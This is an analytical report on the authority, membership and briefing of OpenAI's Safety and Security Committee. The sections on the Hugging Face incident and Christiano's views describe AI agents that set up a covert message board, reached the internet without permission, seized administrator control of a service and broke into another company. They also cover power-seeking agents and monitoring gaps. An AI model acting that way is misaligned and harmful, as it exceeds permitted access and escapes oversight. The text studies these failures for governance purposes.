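The attorney general could still argue that a serious cut to the committee's authority would breach the memorandum, however much notice OpenAI gave. Under paragraph 11, the committee "will continue to have" its authority, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. OpenAI could reply that the memorandum would not include a procedure for changing that authority if changes were forbidden. Both readings are reasonable, and a drafter could have avoided the dispute by replacing "notice" with "written consent".

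### Request, delay, require and approve

The documents and the people who describe them use different verbs for the committee's power. These verbs differ most in what they imply happens when the committee does nothing or management disagrees with it.

| Verb | Where it appears | If the committee does nothing | If management disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Founding announcement, May 2024 | The launch goes ahead | The full board decides |
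| Request | Kolter's interview, November 2025 | The launch goes ahead | Management can refuse, unless another rule obliges it to comply |
| Delay | OpenAI's statements of September 2024 and February 2025 | The launch goes ahead | The launch waits, but nobody has said who decides when the wait ends |
| Require | Paragraph 11 | The launch goes ahead | The company must comply |
| Approve | Paragraph 9 | The launch cannot go ahead | The launch cannot go ahead |

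"Approve" is the only verb that protects against a committee that is busy, uninformed or divided. With the other verbs, the committee has to notice a problem and act before the launch date, and managers who want to launch control much of the information it gets. An approval right requires management to bring the model to the committee and get an answer.

Requiring the committee's approval before a launch also has drawbacks. OpenAI updates its products often, and a few part-time directors cannot study every update. If the requirement covers too many updates, the directors will either delay harmless changes or approve everything without reading it. A company can limit the problem by requiring approval only for new frontier models and for changes that weaken a safeguard, and by giving the committee the power to halt any other launch or update.

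Kolter himself has described the power to delay cautiously. In the interview with O'Brien, days after the agreements, he said the committee could "do things like request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". In May 2026, testifying about occasions when the committee had sought a delay, he used the word "requested". He may simply have been polite, since a request from someone who can also give an order is usually granted, and "things like" suggests that he was giving an example. But a committee that only ever requests delays will not find out whether management accepts that it must comply. If the two sides disagree about that, it would be better to find out before a launch that seriously worries the committee. The simplest protection is for the committee to put each decision in writing and cite the paragraph it is acting under.

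### What "safety and security" covers

OpenAI has not publicly explained what it means by "safety and security." Not For Private Gain points out that, without a definition, nobody outside can know what the committee has a right to approve. It is unclear which harms count and which activities count.

Kolter takes a broad view of harms. He mentioned AI agents that leak data, the theft of model weights, help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and chatbots' effects on people's mental health. These go well beyond the three categories in the Preparedness Framework. This is only the chair's opinion, and OpenAI's lawyers might disagree, but it fits the text, which doesn't list any harms.

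Training is probably within the committee's oversight. Paragraph 9 refers to model "development and deployment", and it is hard to see how development could exclude training. The committee's power to stop a training run is less certain. Its approval right covers company "actions relating to safety and security", and restarting a run after a security incident seems to be one. But paragraph 11, which is clearer, mentions only halting a release. A lawyer for the company could read "up to and including halting the release" as the most the committee may demand. If OpenAI adopts the safety documentation it has proposed for frontier training runs, the committee could reasonably ask to approve it.

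The committee's power over internal use is less clear. Most people would not call giving a model to a company's own engineers a "release", but they might well call it "deployment", as OpenAI does. The Preparedness Framework's safeguards for Critical models also apply to internal use. The committee therefore has good grounds to oversee internal use but weaker grounds to halt it.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether the committee reviewed it. The text does not make clear whether the committee had to. A contract to sell the military the same product other customers get looks like an ordinary commercial decision. But if a contract removes safeguards for a particular customer, or puts a model where OpenAI cannot monitor it, it changes the conditions of deployment, and the committee should have a say.

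The directors' duty may be broader than the committee's approval right. Paragraph 8 applies to safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", while paragraph 9 ties the approval right to its earlier description of model development and deployment. The directors might therefore have to judge a military contract by the mission alone, without needing the committee's approval. The committee's first mandate would have covered such a contract more easily, since it extended to OpenAI's "projects and operations", but at that time the committee could only make recommendations.

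The committee could widen its own remit in one way. Under paragraph 8, safety and security issues include "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that role. If the committee chose to review a military contract, the company's directors would arguably have to treat the contract as a safety matter. They could not then consider the revenue from it, although the committee would still have no veto over the contract.

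Christiano (2026), one of the committee's newer members, described its work in similarly broad terms in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writing that it has a role in "overseeing risk management at OpenAI". That role covers how the whole company handles danger, which is closer to paragraph 9 than to a simple veto on launches.

### Who could sue if the company launched anyway

If the company launched a model that the committee had refused to approve, the nonprofit would have the most direct claim, for breach of the contract required by paragraph 9. The committee could probably not bring that claim by itself, because the parties to the contract are the two organisations. Unless the contract or the consent provides otherwise, the nonprofit's board would have to authorise the lawsuit. Most of the people making that decision would also be directors of the company, because the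 two boards are nearly identical.

They might also share its lawyers. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, one of the operating companies, signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own counsel. A board that relies on the company's lawyers for advice about suing the company is unlikely to sue quickly.

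The nonprofit could instead remove the company's directors, a power the agreements preserve. Removing them would be a severe penalty, but it wouldn't withdraw the model.

California's attorney general could go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which hears disputes under the memorandum. The case would be strong if the nonprofit had never signed the contract or had quietly reduced the committee's authority. If the company had ignored the committee, the attorney general would have to argue that a power the company can ignore is not the power OpenAI promised. That is a good argument, but the nonprofit might answer that it kept its promise and the company broke a different one. This dispute would have been avoided if the company had also signed the memorandum.

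The attorneys general also have powers that do not depend on the agreements. They supervise charities, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* argues that they could step in if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. They could therefore act against directors who gave in to commercial pressure, as well as against a company that disobeyed the committee.

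Stockholders have some legal recourse when a public benefit corporation neglects its purpose. But most of them stand to gain from a launch, so they are unlikely to complain. The memorandum does not give OpenAI's employees, its users or the general public a right to sue.

All of these cases would start too late to keep the model from its first users. In commercial contracts, the parties often agree in advance that a breach would cause damage that money cannot repair, which makes it easier to get an emergency order within days. It is unknown whether OpenAI's contract has such a term.

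### The unpublished documents

Two documents would settle many of these questions, and OpenAI appears to have published neither:

- The unanimous written consent of September 15, 2024, would show whether the committee can act without the full board, and whether it had the power to halt releases before the attorneys general became involved.
- The contract between the nonprofit and the company would show which actions need approval, whether silence counts as approval, how the contract can end and what happens after a breach.

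Not For Private Gain called for the consent in November 2025 and again in September 2026, when it also asked for the relevant language of the contract. The group presumes that OpenAI is complying with paragraph 9 but notes that the company has disclosed nothing about the approval right, including whether it still exists. It also wants confirmation that the right would continue if OpenAI sold shares to the public. California's attorney general should have a copy of the contract, since paragraph 9 requires one.

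Companies may have good reasons to keep parts of such documents private, such as descriptions of security procedures. The definition of the committee's powers seems less likely to be sensitive. Publishing it would help the committee, because managers find it harder to dispute a power that employees, reporters and customers can look up.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 adds almost nothing about the committee's power. It mentions the committee only once, in requiring the company to present material updates of the framework to the committee "for oversight", and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. It includes no step at which the committee approves an update or a launch. If the remaining risk of a model is too high, the company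 may not deploy it without further protections, but the framework gives the committee no part in that judgement. For more detail on launch decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework.

The Irish subsidiary's board oversees the most serious risks for European purposes. The September 2024 consent extends to the nonprofit's "controlled affiliates", which should include the subsidiary, so the committee could presumably halt a European launch. Putting that power in writing would be safer than leaving two boards to work it out during a dispute.

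Not For Private Gain explains that under California's AI safety law, a developer that breaks its own frontier framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI's framework had required the committee's approval before a frontier launch, the state could have punished a launch without that approval, and would not have needed to rely on the memorandum. A million dollars is a small sum for OpenAI, but a finding that it broke the law would be embarrassing, and company lawyers tend to take such risks seriously.

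OpenAI could fix this in its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. The new version could state the committee's power in the terms of paragraph 11 and make its approval a step in the launch process. Until then, the published procedure doesn't require employees to wait for the committee at any point.

### What a binding clause would need to state

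For a company that wants to give a committee a firm power to delay launches, the clause should state:

- which actions need approval, with separate answers for public launches, limited trials, internal use, training runs and contracts that change a model's safeguards;
- that these actions may not begin without the committee's written approval, and that silence is a refusal;
- that the committee may refuse even if the model has passed every test;
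- that the committee decides when its conditions have been met, and how the full board can overrule it;
- that the clause binds the company that launches the model, along with its subsidiaries, and prevails over any internal policy;
- that the committee can hire its own lawyers and sue in the nonprofit's name, and that a court may order an immediate stop;
- that nobody can weaken or end the clause without the written consent of a named outside authority, even after a share sale or a change of control;
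- that the company will publish the clause in full.

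## Choosing the committee's members

A committee's right to refuse a launch is of little use unless its members can tell when to refuse and are willing to do so. Since 2024, OpenAI's chief executive and staff have left its committee, and two AI researchers have joined.

| Date | Change | Directors on the committee afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2024 | OpenAI forms the committee | Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Sam Altman |
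| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman, Nakasone |
| August 8, 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman, Nakasone, Kolter |
| September 16, 2024 | Kolter becomes chair; Altman and Taylor leave | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman |
| September 9, 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman, Christiano |

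As of December 2026, the committee appears to have the same five members. 80,000 Hours' November 2025 podcast episode *OpenAI* lists the four who had served since September 2024, and all four were still on the Foundation's board when Not For Private Gain listed its directors in September 2026. On November 17, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) described Christiano as a current member. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026, but there is no public sign that either joined the committee.

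### Technical expertise

None of the committee's first four members was an AI researcher. CIO Dive described Taylor as a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, D'Angelo as chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Seligman as a former president and general counsel at Sony. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive.

The technical knowledge came from five employees who also sat on the committee. They were OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. They knew the models better than any outsider could, but the committee's first task was to evaluate the company's safeguards, which several of them were responsible for. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported the September reorganisation and named only outside directors as members.

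Kolter had joined a month earlier. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has spent years showing how models' protections fail. That research is unusually close to what the committee has to judge, because a Safeguards Report argues that a model's protections will hold. According to OpenAI (2024), he developed the first deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, meaning that small changes to an input provably cannot change the result. In 2023 his team showed that an automated search could find ways around the safeguards of large language models.

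Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its predecessor. The OpenAI Foundation says his work there included evaluating frontier models for capabilities that affect national security.

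Nakasone, a retired general, led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, so he knows how skilled attackers operate. That is useful to a committee that has to judge whether an AI lab can protect its models from theft. Seligman's legal background is useful because much of the committee's power depends on the wording of a contract.

The committee most clearly lacks expertise in biology. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons as one of its three categories of severe risk, yet no committee member has a published background in the life sciences. Christiano may have dealt with the subject in his government work. The Foundation's wider board includes a physician, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who could fill this gap, although she also sits on the company's board.

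Anyone setting up a committee can check for gaps in its expertise by listing the risks the company tests for and writing beside each the name of a member who understands it. If no member understands a risk, the committee needs another member or an adviser it chooses itself.

### Time

All five members are part-time. When Kolter joined the board, he was running a university department and was also chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI security startup. D'Angelo runs Quora. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and still had a government advisory role when he was appointed. Seligman and Nakasone may have more time because they have retired from the careers that made them known.

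As chair, Kolter has the right to observe the company's board and committee meetings. This could take up much more of his time, since the 2025 agreements require at least three committees, for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. As a professor with two industry roles, he could hardly attend every meeting.

Members' ability to free up time at short notice matters more than the total hours they can give. The review of GPT-6 Astra had to fit into 27 days. A director who can give two days each quarter may do well on an audit committee but be unable to help with a review that short. Candidates should commit to a set number of days during any launch review, and the company should tell them the expected dates early. If a member cannot take part, the review should wait or an alternate should step in. Otherwise the most overworked members will tend to accept whatever management recommends.

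80,000 Hours describes the members as volunteers, but it is hard to demand several weeks of intense work from a volunteer. A large fee from the company, however, would give members a financial reason to avoid conflict with it. A reasonable compromise is for the nonprofit to pay members a fixed fee, set before their term starts, with no shares in the company.

### Financial independence

Paragraph 15 of OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any "relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The company's own board decides who meets this standard.

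Not For Private Gain takes a stricter view. It accepts that only Altman is an employee or manager, so the board passes on a narrow definition. But it argues that most directors are entangled with OpenAI's business to a degree that could affect their judgement when the mission and the company's profits conflict. It counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

| Director | Tie | Role on the committee |
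|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer | Current member |
| Sam Altman | Holds investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences | Left in September 2024 |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | Left in September 2024 |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data centre fund | None |
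| David Vélez | Leads Nubank, an OpenAI customer | None announced |
| Robin Vince | Leads the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer | None announced |

The committee does better than the board on this measure. Three of its four founding directors are in the table, but only one of its five current members is.

D'Angelo's tie to OpenAI is real, though it is hard to say whether it favours launching or delaying. Quora's Poe gives users access to many companies' models, so Quora benefits when OpenAI launches a better one and has reason to stay on good terms with a major supplier. But Poe also competes with ChatGPT for users. He might therefore favour a launch, or be accused of delaying one to help Quora. The simplest remedy is to disclose the size of the contract and have him step aside when a decision would affect Quora much more than other customers.

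One fair argument for OpenAI's looser standard is that the company sells to so many businesses that a ban on every customer would exclude a large share of the people who know how to run a technology company. A bank that pays for ChatGPT also stands to profit less from a particular launch than a company that resells the model. But the directors who apply the standard have similar ties themselves, and they are judging colleagues. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose which directors it considers independent and how it decides. A numerical limit would also help, such as a cap on the share of either company's revenue that can come from the other.

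A bigger problem is that paragraph 15's test covers only the company's board, which does not include Kolter or Christiano. Paragraph 16 requires the company's audit, pay and nominations committees to consist solely of independent directors. The memorandum has no such rule for the safety committee, though the unpublished consent of September 2024 may contain one.

Kolter's role at Gray Swan shows why a standard for the safety committee would be useful. Not For Private Gain does not count it as a commercial tie, and there may be no conflict. But AI developers are natural customers for an AI security startup, so the committee should know whether Gray Swan does business with OpenAI. For Christiano, the obvious question is whether he kept any OpenAI shares from his years there, which the OpenAI Foundation's announcement did not address.

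The Foundation did address Christiano's role as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In that role, he will stay out of all matters that involve OpenAI and out of all model evaluations. This broad recusal should keep his board seat from influencing the government's tests, but it also means the government loses an expert evaluator. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies are hiring senior officials to influence regulation.

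### Christiano's reasons for joining and what he has said since

On the day of his appointment, Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the AI industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He described his decision as "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and wrote that the world should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

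His argument has two parts, and the first is about speed. If AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each improvement produces more and better automated researchers, which can then find further improvements. Christiano thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power. In that case, he expects six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He was very unsure when full automation would arrive, and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

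The second part is about motives. Developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these numbers were his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

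By November his estimate was higher. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview that Patel (2026) published on November 16, he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the current pace continued. The November takeover estimate was a rough remark in conversation, so it is not exactly comparable with his earlier one, but he had clearly become more worried in the ten weeks since he joined. Constantin reports that he had also called a takeover within three years a high risk when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto a week before the interview was published.

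Christiano also argued in the interview that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. As evidence, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Constantin reports that Christiano expected the security fixes to take months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people share his view.

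Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and said he was not reporting the board's views, so his comments are not the committee's position, but they do bear on its work. His main demand is about research and training, where the committee's authority is less certain than it is over launches. He also told Patel that if a developer built a very powerful model and then delayed it for safety reasons, someone might well steal the model or the methods behind it. On that view, a committee needs to check the company's security before it holds back a dangerous model, because a delay only helps if nobody steals the model.

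A member who has already disagreed with the company in public has shown that he is willing to do it. Some companies would see such an outspoken director as a liability, and a manager might complain that Christiano has made up his mind before seeing the evidence on any particular launch, but strong views about the general risk are different from a financial interest in the result. Before Christiano joined, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who works with Not For Private Gain, raised the concern, as summarised by 80,000 Hours, that the committee has real power but may lack the will to use it under commercial pressure. A candidate's record of disagreeing with powerful people is probably the best available evidence of that will, although a single member can still be outvoted.

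### The second nonprofit-only director

The 2025 agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026, one year after its restructuring, to have a second director, besides the committee's chair, who serves on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The rule addresses the overlap between the two boards. In early September, the chair, Kolter, was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board.

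Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Being an observer should not disqualify him, because the agreements also give Kolter observer rights and still treat Kolter as a nonprofit-only director. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano had joined both boards, which would have disqualified him, but the Foundation's announcement is the better authority.

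Whether OpenAI met the requirement depends on which state's wording applies. The Delaware Department of Justice describes a commitment that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, will not sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano satisfy that commitment.

California's version is less clear. Paragraph 14 of the memorandum requires that "at least one current NFP director (in addition to the SSC Chair)" serve only on the nonprofit's board within the year. There are two ways to read "current":

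- If it means a director at the time of signing, in October 2025, Christiano does not count. One of the directors from that time would have had to give up a seat on the company's board, and there is no public sign that anyone did.
- If it means a director at the time of the deadline, Christiano counts and OpenAI complied.

The first reading fits the ordinary meaning of "current", which in a signed document usually refers to the date of signing. Under the second reading, the word adds little to the sentence. But the second reading fits the purpose better, because a new director from outside reduces the overlap between the boards and has no history of approving the company's decisions. It also matches Delaware's terms, and the two attorneys general negotiated in parallel. OpenAI has probably done enough to comply, and California's attorney general does not appear to have objected, but a strict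 reader could still argue that OpenAI missed the California deadline.

Even on the generous reading, the change is small. If nobody else has left or joined, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, including three of the safety committee's five members (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman). If the committee decides by simple majority, those three could clear a launch over the objections of both nonprofit-only members. The three must consider only the mission when they decide on safety, but they also attend the meetings where the company discusses its revenue and rivals. A company that wants a more separate committee could require nonprofit-only directors to hold most of the committee's seats, and give them observer rights on the company's board so that they hear the same discussions.

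### Specialists and generalists

A specialist can question the evidence directly. Kolter or Christiano, for example, could ask how long Irregular had to test Astra, whether better tools would have changed the mixed results, and how much a single failure proves. A director without that background would probably have to accept management's interpretation of the results.

Specialists may also share assumptions with the people they are checking, because they have often trained in the same places, worked with the same colleagues and come to trust the same kinds of test. Christiano used to lead a research team at OpenAI and helped develop a training method that the whole industry adopted. He is more alarmed than most people in the field, so this kind of background doesn't necessarily make a specialist too relaxed. But his forecast of a very rapid acceleration is much more common among AI researchers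 than outside their field, and a committee made up entirely of people who share it might give too little attention to more ordinary harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a troubled user.

A generalist is more detached and can be good at noticing when an organisation is fooling itself. A former general counsel has probably seen managers play down bad news, and does not need to understand a benchmark to ask who checked it or why the launch date cannot move. But a generalist depends heavily on briefings, and is less likely to notice if management leaves out a failed test.

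The best committee has both generalists and specialists, with at least two specialists. Between September 2024 and September 2026, Kolter was the only AI researcher on OpenAI's committee, so if he had misjudged a technical question, no other member would have been well placed to correct him. Now that Christiano is also a member, the generalists can hear two experts disagree. It helps if the specialists come from different parts of the field, as these two do, and if at least one of them has never worked for the company.

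## Briefing the committee

OpenAI's committee now includes two AI researchers, but they can only question the evidence they receive. OpenAI promises to brief the committee when it plans a major launch, but the company's worst safety failure of 2026 began in tests of a research model that it never meant to launch.

### What the committee is entitled to see

The committee can get information in five ways:

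| Route | What the committee gets | Where the right comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Launch briefings | Management's account of the safety tests for each major release | OpenAI's announcement of September 2024 |
| Regular reports | Technical assessments of current and future models, and the results of monitoring after release | The same announcement |
| Contact with staff | "Regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams | The same announcement |
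| Reports on demand | Whatever the committee requires from leadership | The Preparedness Framework |
| The chair's observer seat | The information the company's directors get, including on safety and security | The 2025 agreements |

This is broad on paper, since the "future models" in OpenAI's announcement could include one that is still in training. But only the launch briefing has a specific trigger, a "major" release, and OpenAI has not defined "major". The committee hears about anything else only if someone decides to tell it or a member thinks to ask. An incident in a test environment could therefore go unreported without anyone breaking a published rule.

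Contact with staff could be the most valuable of the five, because the people who run the tests see problems first. Its value depends on who picks the "representatives" and whether their managers sit in on the conversation, and the announcement covers neither point. A committee should choose the staff it talks to and meet them without their managers.

The documents OpenAI writes for regulators won't fill the gap either. The risk assessments in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework apply to models the company has deployed externally. They apply to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

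### How a launch review runs

The first review OpenAI made public was of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee had examined the launch criteria for o1 and the results of its safety evaluations. Reviewing the criteria is good practice, particularly if directors see them before the results, because management then can't quietly lower a pass mark after a bad score. OpenAI did not say which the directors saw first, how long they had, or whether they asked for any changes.

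The chief executive was probably one of the reviewers, since Altman only left the committee in the reorganisation that the same announcement described.

Kolter gave more detail in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he described a "final review" by the committee and said that many times members had first asked for information or more data, which delayed the model. He also said that management had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

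Kolter's testimony suggests that the first set of documents often isn't enough, and that management has waited for the committee's questions to be answered, although the Preparedness Framework doesn't require it to. This is encouraging, but he was describing his own committee, and the quoted passage gives no dates or models, so outsiders can't check whether the questions were searching.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face breach

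The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were looking for material to help them finish OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, and announced it the next day.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates when staff saw signs of trouble but no date when anyone told the committee, so the answers below are partly inference.

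- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that agents had set up to communicate with one another, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. Did the committee hear of it? OpenAI has not said. It seems unlikely, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board even in early July.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI describes no escalation beyond the responders, to the committee or to anyone else.
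- On July 5, after an internal service had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline. Whether the committee knew is undisclosed. The next day, OpenAI did report the underlying software flaw to the company that makes the service.
- On July 7, cybersecurity evaluations resumed. It is unknown whether the committee had any say in this, or knew that testing had stopped.
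- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Management had not yet made the connection, so it could not have told the committee about it.
- On July 19, another alert led to the investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on July 20. Response teams reported regularly to executives. The committee must have known by July 24 at the latest, because news reports that day quoted OpenAI on the committee's role.

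Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI was conducting its review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". In August, OpenAI added that the investigation and repairs had gone through its "established safety governance processes", and described the committee's general role. Both statements would be true whether the committee had directed the investigation closely or had heard one presentation.

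OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew of any warning sign before July 20, or what the committee asked the company to do afterwards. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how it had kept the committee informed, and suggested doing so in the annual public report that the 2025 agreements require. OpenAI does not appear to have answered.

The independent investigation could not settle the matter. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of the investigators work for METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, and the third works for Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, which excludes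 everything staff saw in May and June and the discovery on July 5. They also studied how the agents behaved, not who told whom inside the company.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). The committee can get answers more easily than a senator because it can require a report from leadership.

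### Where the information stopped

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. Anyone designing a committee would find it more useful to know how far knowledge of each sign spread within the company. On June 27, the responders knew that agents were using a message board. Over a week later, according to OpenAI, neither the board's existence nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

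The information therefore seems to have stopped well below the executives who brief the committee. Management could have told the directors everything it knew in early July and still left out the most important fact. The company needed a rule requiring staff to report certain facts upwards, whether or not the person on call thought they were serious, because better briefings from executives would not have fixed the problem.

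It is hard to say how much difference an earlier notice would have made. On June 27, the directors might well have accepted the on-call staff's advice, as most people would. Notice might have mattered more on July 5, because responders had found a serious compromise of an internal system and the company planned to resume the same kind of testing within two days. Nakasone would probably have wanted to know who was responsible before testing restarted. This judgment benefits from hindsight, as does OpenAI's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

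The committee's existing rights were poorly suited to the incident. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an internal research prototype, which would never have reached the committee as a launch. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, but the agents in the tests used a version with reduced safeguards. Reports on customer use would not have covered those tests.

Another OpenAI incident in the same period fell between launches. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company handled this incident better, but a committee would still want to hear about it because it was evidence that the tests in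 its launch briefings were missing failures.

OpenAI has since planned a faster way to pass on alarms. Its monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop or restart work. The incident response plan names security, safety and research teams but does not specify when anyone must notify the committee. Adding this requirement would take almost no effort.

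### Who helps the committee read what it receives

OpenAI's technical report on the breach is 37 pages long and the independent report is 91, by Fortune's count. The committee's five part-time members would need most of a day to read both properly, and longer to work out what was missing. They also had Astra to review that summer.

The members of OpenAI's safety committee appear to have no staff of their own, although Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. As of September, the nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own. The group asked OpenAI to disclose what money, staff and access to its technology it gives the committee, with figures that outsiders could track from year to year.

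OpenAI does not appear to have replied. The committee may have unannounced help, such as a lawyer or company staff who prepare its papers. The 2025 agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, so if the committee has no staff, it has good grounds to ask for them.

The company's advisers cannot replace the committee's own. OpenAI responded to the breach with help from outside lawyers and from experts it had retained to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike. They may have done excellent work, but they were working for the organisation under investigation. Appointing Christiano gave the committee more expertise, and he wrote that he hoped to provide "assistance in a critical moment", but a director who has to vote on the result should not also have to do all the staff work.

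Even two or three employees would help a lot. One should be able to read raw test results and run their own checks on a model. Another could keep a record of what the committee has asked for and what it has received, so that unanswered questions aren't forgotten after a launch. The nonprofit should hire and pay them, and they should report to the committee's chair.

The committee also depends on the people who write its briefings, and OpenAI reorganised that work in the summer of 2026. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over the head of safety's role. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing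 teams.

OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks. That could improve the individual assessments, since each goes to a specialist. But a model's risks can combine, as when an agent that is good at hacking also tends to ignore its instructions. Somebody has to write about the combination, and the committee should know who that is.

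### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. On October 8 the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

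The two sides disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. OpenAI called the conduct a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (Associated Press, 2026). It has not published the details.

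In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required or leaking information for a news article about Astra's design. Korbak has said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes.

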